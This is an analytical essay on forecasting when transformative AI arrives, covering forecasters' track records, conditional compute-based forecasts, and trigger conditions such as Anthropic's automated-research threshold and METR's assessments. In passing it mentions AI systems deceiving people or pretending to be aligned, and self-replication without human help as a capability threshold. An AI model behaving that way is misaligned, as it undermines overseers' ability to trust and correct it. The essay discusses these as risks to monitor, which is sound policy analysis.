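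Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on that question alone. The best substitute is their record on shorter-term questions about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

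The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

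By the time the panel's spring 2026 survey closed, AI had nearly reached the level experts were predicting for the end of the year. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

These misses are correlated. If AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too slow, so a dozen misses may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent ones. They still suggest that the centre of many distributions is too late, and a forecaster can't fix that by widening the distribution equally on both sides.

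Ord told Wiblin, however, that progress on benchmarks doesn't reveal how many benchmarks remain. AI keeps going from weak to near-perfect scores, but it may have one more layer of ability to master before AGI, or ten. Forecasters could therefore underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right about when AGI will arrive. This is reasonable, but it also makes Ord's own distribution harder to check.

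His distribution still gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years of the essay, by about March 2029. Kokotajlo's distribution in the same essay gave TED-AI a 28% chance by January 2029. The milestones differ and both distributions are broad, but the gap between 10% and 28% would matter to someone deciding how urgently to act.

### One curve, two beliefs

A forecaster may give a wide distribution because they are generally unsure how fast progress will be, or because they hold a definite view that the milestone will arrive soon if some mechanism works and much later if it doesn't. Readers can't tell which from the median and the 80% interval. In the table, hypothetical forecaster C gives a 40% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to reach the milestone between 2027 and 2031. Otherwise, C expects it between 2041 and 2070, with each year equally likely.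 Forecaster D has no such theory and spreads the probability more evenly.

| | Forecaster C | Forecaster D |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028 | 2028 |
| Median | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90th percentile | 2065 | 2065 |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2031 | 40% | 17% |
| Chance of arrival from 2032 to 2040 | 0% | 21% |

C and D would both say "2045, with an 80% interval from 2028 to 2065". But C gives more than twice as high a chance of arrival in the next five years as D does, and no chance of arrival in the nine years after that. They would also react differently to news. Strong evidence in 2028 that the feedback loop was working would make C nearly certain of arrival by 2031, while strong evidence that it had failed would make C almost rule that out. We can't tell from D's numbers how D would respond to either.

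Erdil, for example, told Patel that his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly, on a fixed stock of computing power, that years of progress take months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while his median for full automation is 2040. Suppose he gives it 15%, and that it would lead to full automation well before 2040. For his overall chance of full automation by 2040 to be 50%, his chance without a singularity in the next three years must be about 41% (35/85), so his median in that case is later than 2040. Giving only the 2040 median leaves out both the chance of a singularity within three years and the later date he expects without one.

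Ord's curve may have a similar structure. He told Wiblin that very advanced AI might mostly take small tweaks to current systems, in which case growth could be explosive, or it might need rare new ideas. He thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that could be a sign that new ideas are needed. If his curve combines these two possibilities, his median of 2038 may fall between an earlier date for the first and a later date for the second.

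Publishing the whole curve helps, because C's would show two separate humps. But real beliefs overlap more than C's, and the humps can merge into one long tail. A forecaster who holds two beliefs should therefore give a separate curve for each and state the weight on each. This is the division between mechanism and date described earlier.

### Planning with a wide spread

Ord warns that officials may hear "the experts don't know" and choose whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, since it probably won't until the events have begun, when only crude responses are left.

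He wants governments to hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments hedge too little, while people who already work on AI safety may hedge too much. If transformative AI came later, the world would be different, perhaps with other leading companies and a changed balance between the United States and China. He told Wiblin that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

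Under a broad distribution, slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

One commenter agreed with much of the essay but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines. They gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They also argued that work on short timelines achieves more, because it is easier to plan for a world like today's and because early arrival is riskier. They expected this work to be more useful if AI came late than work on long timelines would be if AI came early.

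The dates matter less to this dispute than they seem to. On the commenter's figures, a five-year project keeps 50% of its value instead of 80%, which a project twice as good would easily make up for. The value of preparing for early arrival matters more. Let p be the chance that AI arrives early, and measure everything against a unit of work aimed at late arrival, which achieves 1 if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early. A unit of work aimed at early arrival achieves L if AI comes early and t if it comes late. The early-arrival work is the better choice when

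L > (1 − t)(1 − p) / p

With Ord's p of 0.2, L has to be greater than 4 if no value carries over (t = 0) and greater than 2 if half does. With the commenter's p of 0.5, the thresholds are 1 and 0.5. Someone could accept Ord's whole distribution and still follow the commenter's advice if they thought work on early arrival was five times as effective.

Work done in case AGI comes soon could also do harm if AGI is far off. Another reader pointed out that AI companies justify building more powerful systems by saying that AGI may come soon and that they should be at the forefront when it does. If AGI is far off, that work brings it closer.

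The formula treats every unit of work as equally valuable, but the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the first. This is a good reason for Ord's preferred solution, a portfolio in which different people specialise in different periods, so that individuals don't each have to hedge. He told Wiblin that people who can achieve something now should carry on, and that people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first. He does not think everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two.

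Mowshowitz reached a similar view in November 2026, although he gives superintelligence in 2027 a much higher chance than Ord does. He rejects plans that assume the crucial events will happen after 2027, and plans that rely on them happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer. Few individual projects could meet both conditions, but a government or large funder could by supporting several.

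## Forecasting on condition that inputs keep growing

When transformative AI arrives depends on how much computing power AI companies will have and what they can build with it. A single distribution over dates combines both uncertainties, so readers can't tell how much of its width comes from each. A conditional forecast assumes that compute grows along a stated path and covers only the uncertainty about what companies can build with it. Whether compute will follow that path is a separate question, which people who know about chip factories and capital markets may be better placed to answer.

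### Climate models as a test case

Climate scientists have made forecasts of this kind since the 1970s, so there has been time to check them. A climate model calculates how much the Earth warms for a given forcing, which is a change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. To forecast a temperature, modellers must also assume how the forcing will change over time. That depends on population, technology and politics, which physicists can't be expected to predict.

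Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, therefore scored the physics separately from the guesses about emissions. They collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and compared them with observations up to 2017, or up to the end of the projection if that came sooner. One test compared projected and observed warming over time. The other compared warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

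implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

Here 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. A projection passed a test if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero.

Only about nine of the 17 projections had the forcing roughly right. Ten passed the test on warming over time, and 14 passed the test on implied response. The best-known case is the 1988 model of James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario they called the most plausible projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Dividing that out leaves an overshoot of about 21%, small enough to pass the test on implied response. The error came largely from overestimating methane and halocarbons, so a critic who looked only at temperatures would have wrongly blamed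 the physics.

Separate scoring also exposes forecasts that were right by luck. A 1970 projection by J. M. Mitchell scored 0.91 out of 1 on warming over time but only 0.41 on implied response. Gavin Schmidt, who co-authored the study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell's model was too sensitive and his forcing too low, so the errors cancelled out. Across all the projections, the average score was 0.69 on both tests, so correcting for forcing did not raise the average, but it did show which models had the physics right.

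The correction works badly when inputs change abruptly. Hansen's low-emissions scenario had roughly constant forcing after 2000. Oceans warm slowly, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing levels off, which makes the simple ratio misleading. The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) objects to the whole second test. He argues that forcing and temperature have different statistical properties, so regressing one on the other gives false precision. When he used year-to-year changes instead, the range for the observed response included both zero and implausibly high values. If he is right, the 14 passes are only weak evidence for the physics. AI forecasters have far shorter records to work with.

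### The compute-slowdown forecast

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how METR's time horizon would grow if compute growth slowed. It starts from the observation that the horizon and OpenAI's total research and development compute had each grown at a steady exponential rate up to 2025.

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. The authors assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments:

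Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

F can be any smooth function. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement in algorithms takes more experiments than the last. λ measures how much it helps to add experimental compute.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If algorithms fall behind, the fraction rises and progress speeds up until they catch up. According to the paper, this should take only months when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

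Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total compute, then

growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute

Compute and the horizon had both grown at constant rates, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and cites an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, ten times as much compute, and the better algorithms that come with it, would make the horizon nearly eight times as long.

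Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, were used to test whether ε is constant. Models within each family differ in training compute but use the same algorithms. If ε is constant, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single shared slope fitted 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fit levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the big ones. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The paper doesn't treat the test as decisive, because it covers only two families and there is some evidence that returns to compute fall at the top end.

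The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press, to estimate future compute, and extends growth beyond that at the 2029–30 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extrapolated. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

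More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose growth halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend is delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 by four. The delays are also longer if returns to compute are falling, as the levelling-off in the data might suggest. Allowing for this raised the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

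The seven-year figure is fragile because it depends on how long the horizon gets before compute growth slows. The baseline extrapolates the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was already 3.1 hours in May 2026, and reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes 5.75 more doublings. If each doubling takes four months, as Kokotajlo estimated this spring, AI reaches one-month tasks at 80% reliability in about April 2028, when the slowdown has barely started and so causes almost no delay.

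METR may not be able to tell when that happens, because one-month tasks are far longer than its tests can measure reliably. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### The mechanism behind the compute forecast

The forecast also depends on the assumption, in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Adding researchers, human or AI, therefore has no effect. This rules out the software-only singularity over which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their model holds only until such a singularity begins.

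The test on Llama and Qwen can't settle the question because it compares models with the same algorithms. It provides evidence about what more training compute does, but not about what makes algorithms improve.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, including staff growth of 1.6 times a year, it calculates that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation covers only human staff, so the small difference doesn't show that labour hardly matters. On the same figures, if compute growth fell from four times a year to two, effective research labour would need to grow nearly sevenfold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company could hire people that fast, but it might be able to add AI researchers that fast. Those who expect a software-only singularity think such labour can make up for scarce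 experiments, while sceptics doubt that it can do so for long.

Recent evidence counts against the strict version of the assumption. Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress there to 1.7 times its historical rate. If that is right, compute is not the only effective input, although it could still become the limiting one later.

The ratio between compute growth and horizon growth may also have changed before then. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's total computing power did not start growing faster to match. It grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total includes compute used to serve customers, so this is only a rough check on the research compute in the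 model. But it is the same kind of check that Hausfather and colleagues made, and it suggests that the relationship is less stable than a single line through the data implies.

### How fast compute is growing

A conditional forecast leaves someone else to work out which path inputs are likely to follow. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would probably slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying them takes about six months. A new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI.

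The delays would accumulate because investors are unlikely to increase their spending a thousandfold at once. They would rather expand about tenfold at a time and see the returns before expanding again, so longer build times would delay each decision. If OpenAI's stock of compute had kept growing about 2.2 times a year, as it was at the time, the company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer build times, Epoch expected it around 2035. Epoch acknowledged that the delay might be shorter, since xAI had built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and automation could speed up construction.

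The 2026 figures don't yet show this slowdown at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing three times a year at OpenAI and four times at Anthropic. Both rates are faster than the 2.2 times a year that the 2025 argument started from. Growth is slower for the world as a whole. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while an earlier Epoch estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022. The table adds Epoch's figure for the largest single site, which has doubled every seven months.

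| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents, worldwide | 4.6 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times |
| Computing power of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times |
| Total AI computing capacity, worldwide | 2.6 times |
| New AI computing capacity per quarter, worldwide | 2.5 times |

"If compute keeps growing at its current rate" could refer to any of these rows, and the choice changes the forecast. If a company's compute growth fell from 4x a year to 2.5x, and the growth rate of its time horizon fell in proportion, that rate would drop by about a third, and a four-month doubling time would become six months. Someone who relies on the automation-feedback argument may care more about the first row, because the quantity in it limits how many AI researchers can work at once.

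Companies can grow faster than the world total only by taking a larger share of it. In May, Epoch estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. If the world total grew 2.6 times a year instead, they would reach 80% in a little over three years. After that, the leading companies can grow only as fast as the industry can build, which will be a harder test of the lead-time argument.

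### Assuming no deliberate slowdown

The AI Futures Project instead conditions its forecasts on development going as fast as is technically feasible. It adopted this condition in August 2026 because it thought this more informative than estimating how likely various degrees of slowdown were. The condition mainly removes politics from the forecast. It doesn't fix a path for the inputs, so the forecasters still estimate how compute and research staff will grow.

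The boundary is not always clear. For example, it is hard to say whether development would still be as fast as technically feasible if investors lost confidence and stopped paying for data centres.

This kind of forecast is useful to people who can decide whether the condition holds. In the November update that put SAR in 2027, Lifland and colleagues also urged companies and governments to pause or slow development. A forecast that allowed for a likely pause would have given later dates, and readers might have concluded that a pause was less urgent.

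Readers easily overlook the condition, and authors sometimes make this worse. The November update states its condition in brackets in the text but leaves it out of the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". McKitrick similarly complains that many authors in climate research presented high-emissions scenarios as "business as usual", although actual carbon dioxide levels had followed the bottom of the projected range for 30 years. That label made a forecast of what would happen under unusually high emissions look like a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted.

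### Getting from conditions to a date

Many decisions need an overall probability, and a conditional forecast alone can't provide it. If T is the event that the milestone arrives by a certain date, then

P(T) = Σ P(T | path) × P(path)

The sum covers every possible path for the inputs. The paths must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so the forecaster has to include a moratorium or a collapse in investment even if the conditional forecast excluded them. If a forecaster gives dates for three scenarios but no probabilities, readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, and they may treat the middle scenario as the forecast.

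A disputed mechanism has to go into the sum as well. Let m be the assumption that AI researchers don't speed up algorithmic progress. For each path,

P(T | path) = P(T | path, m) × P(m | path) + P(T | path, not m) × P(not m | path)

Whitfill and colleagues help estimate only the first of the four terms on the right. A reader who treats their seven-year delay as a general forecast implicitly sets P(m | path) to 1.

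Publishing a rule is more useful than publishing a few scenarios, because people can apply a rule to whatever path compute takes. The paper's web app converts any path of compute into a path for the time horizon. In 2030, critics can enter the real figures and check the rule, even if OpenAI's projections are far off.

The hardest problem is that the inputs depend on how well AI does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But Anthropic can raise so much money largely because its AI sells. In May, Epoch estimated that once the leading companies can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thought this feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic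 growth.

The compute-slowdown model gives the time horizon that would follow if someone set compute to a certain path, but the formula requires the chance of T in worlds where compute actually follows that path. If compute is still quadrupling every year in 2032, AI has probably already transformed much of the economy, so T is much more likely than the model's rule implies. If compute growth stalls, one reason may be that customers found AI disappointing, which makes T less likely than the rule implies.

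Investment in AI depends partly on how well AI works, so a forecaster can work forward a year at a time, estimating next year's compute from this year's AI and the following year's AI from that compute. The result is harder to explain than a date that assumes a fixed path for inputs, but it accounts for that dependence.

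## Naming trigger conditions instead of dates

A decision-maker can sometimes avoid relying on a forecast date by deciding in advance what to do when a particular event, called a trigger condition, happens. For example, a government might plan to send inspectors into AI companies once AI does half of their research, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040.

Holden Karnofsky described the approach in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to have safeguards Y in place if an AI model has capability X, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky wanted a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI development unnecessarily. Three months later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might deserve such commitments.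 Anthropic had already put the approach into practice with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, noted that commitments of this kind suit people with very different beliefs about AI progress. Someone who expects capability X in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can agree on what to do when it arrives. But the approach depends on accurate tests of whether AI has the capability.

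### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The most developed example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which it defines in two parts:

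- **Speed.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- **Cause.** Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

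Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. A company that normally increases effective compute ninefold a year would have to increase it 81-fold in one year. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

In July, Anthropic also specified that the trigger is not met when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and AI makes up the difference. AI is then doubling the pace of research, but overall progress is no faster than before and may continue at that rate. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, so the trigger tests the automation-feedback argument itself. Anthropic had already clarified the definition in April, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

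Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for misbehaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment tests, better internal testing of its safeguards, and public reports that outsiders review. It began some of this work early, and had launched the security projects by April 2026.

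None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop. It promises to delay development if it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument and its safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. It recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, including security against attackers backed by the most capable states, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

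The company's earlier promise was firmer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a binary trigger, which would have required it to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the critical commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky advocated the change and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. A defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. Anthropic weakened its promised response nine months before it declared that the condition for that response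 had been met.

### Whether Anthropic has met the threshold

Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) traced what Anthropic told investors through three versions of its share prospectus. Over the same two weeks, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's earlier position, and Cotra gave her own interpretation of METR's evidence.

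| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators point to acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |
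| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its new model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has determined that it has met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and its policy allows this by including the word "expect". This makes sense because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind those models is already finished. On 2 November Anthropic disclosed that it had previously identified an acceleration only after it happened.

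However, a trigger is supposed to let people act on an observation instead of a forecast, and Anthropic met this one with a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecast now and will have trouble scoring it later.

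METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times in July, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

### Choosing what to measure

Anthropic's threshold is close to the danger Anthropic warns of, but applying it requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a simpler approach in which companies compare models by their perplexity.

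In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next fragment of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about that fragment. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

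Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a number as its trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate measure. He quotes a commenter who thinks a perplexity limit would work better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

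Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and write code, which does not change their pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Kaplan fears that if companies capped pretraining alone, they would use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

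Companies also measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.76 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that chose its own test could keep its loss from falling below a limit by choosing code that is hard for its models to predict.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that, among reasoning models anyone can download, those built on base models of equal perplexity improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75%. If the same applied to leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would apply, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into later training, which would make the cap even less effective. These results support Kaplan's criticism of a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining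 such a limit with other measurements.

Another trigger condition could use the share of research that AI leads. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February and 26% in August. Leading means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. This share is closer to the mechanism than perplexity is, but it depends on how a company classifies its own work.

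Companies can measure perplexity early and precisely, but they can infer little from it about what a finished model can do. The rate of progress is closer to what people worry about, but the evidence for it comes late and is disputed among experts. A company could use both. In its policy, Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

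### Who measures, and how sure they must be

Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and another senior official make the final decisions about risk. METR gave an outside view in 2026, based on staff interviews and on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

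METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so the public could not see it even though the assessment was independent. OpenAI's proposals provide less for independent checking, since The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either of the two essays OpenAI published in November. Kaplan's reply, however, suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies.

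Even a well-informed evaluator will be uncertain, so a trigger also has to specify how sure people must be before they act. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the acceleration at a factor of about 2, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. If later estimates have the same relative uncertainty, a company with a threshold of 2 that acts only when the whole range is above it would wait until the central estimate reached about 3. A company with the same threshold that acts as soon as the top of the range reaches it would act at a central estimate of about 1.3.

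The right standard of evidence for a trigger depends on the action it sets off. Better logs and security are useful even if the acceleration fades, so a company can accept many false alarms before improving them. A year's pause is far more expensive, and people who pause for a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

Anthropic has already relaxed one trigger because it seemed premature. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. That decision may have been correct, but if companies can relax a trigger whenever it seems too sensitive, they may never have to act on one.

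### The fire-alarm objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for an unmistakable sign will wait too long. He described an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm helps mainly because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI and argued that even people close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. His example was Wilbur Wright, who thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away and flew two years later.

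The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. Anthropic named a sign in advance, METR looked for it, and Anthropic then declared that it had appeared. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report led many people to shorten their timelines. In the same month, the AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

But the declaration did not serve as an alarm. Anthropic put it in an amended prospectus, and Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. In the days before the declaration, Anthropic, METR and Cotra had described the company's position in three different ways. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's report surprised anyone, because people inside the companies had been warning loudly that timelines were short. That fits Yudkowsky's argument that information alone often doesn't move people.

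*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. AI has now done or nearly done everything on the list, so the essay argues that companies should pause. Such triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and some may have turned out less dangerous than people would have expected. Still, the exercise shows why commitments need to be written down beforehand. Otherwise, people can get used to each warning sign as it appears.

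Yudkowsky's explanation fits the companies' behaviour less well, because they have noticed the danger but believe that acting alone would achieve little. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow AI development without regulation. OpenAI's leaders say they paused the training and testing of their top models in September, even though this put them at a real competitive disadvantage, so a company can act alone for a while. A trigger condition could help if several companies agreed to act on it together.

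### The time left after a trigger

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Let L be the lead time, from the moment the condition is actually met to the outcome it warns of. Let D be the delay before anyone recognises this, and M the time needed to put safeguards in place. If work begins only when people recognise the trigger, the safeguards are ready in time when

L > D + M

The 2026 case gives rough values for D and M. If Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to say so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of improving internal safeguard testing and reached it in October, about seven and a half months later. Other safeguards take longer. Anthropic doubts that moving work onto isolated networks is feasible within one to two years, and it thinks powerful AI may arrive in that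 time.

The lead time L is much harder to estimate. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives less than a year from the present acceleration to superintelligence. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume that current trends continue. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research labour, L could be decades. A lead time, like a date, therefore combines beliefs about whether the mechanism works and how long it takes if it does.

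The table shows the chance of finishing a project in time if L has a median of one year or four years. For simplicity, it assumes that the outcome has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives. The chance that L exceeds x months is then 2^(−x/m), where m is the median in months.

| Median lead time | 7.5-month project, no delay | 7.5-month project, four-month delay | 18-month project, four-month delay |
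|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 65% | 51% | 28% |
| 4 years | 90% | 85% | 73% |

If the median is one year and recognition takes four months, even the shorter project is about as likely to fail as to succeed. It helps to start before the trigger, as Anthropic did with its testing, but deciding how early to start still requires a forecast.

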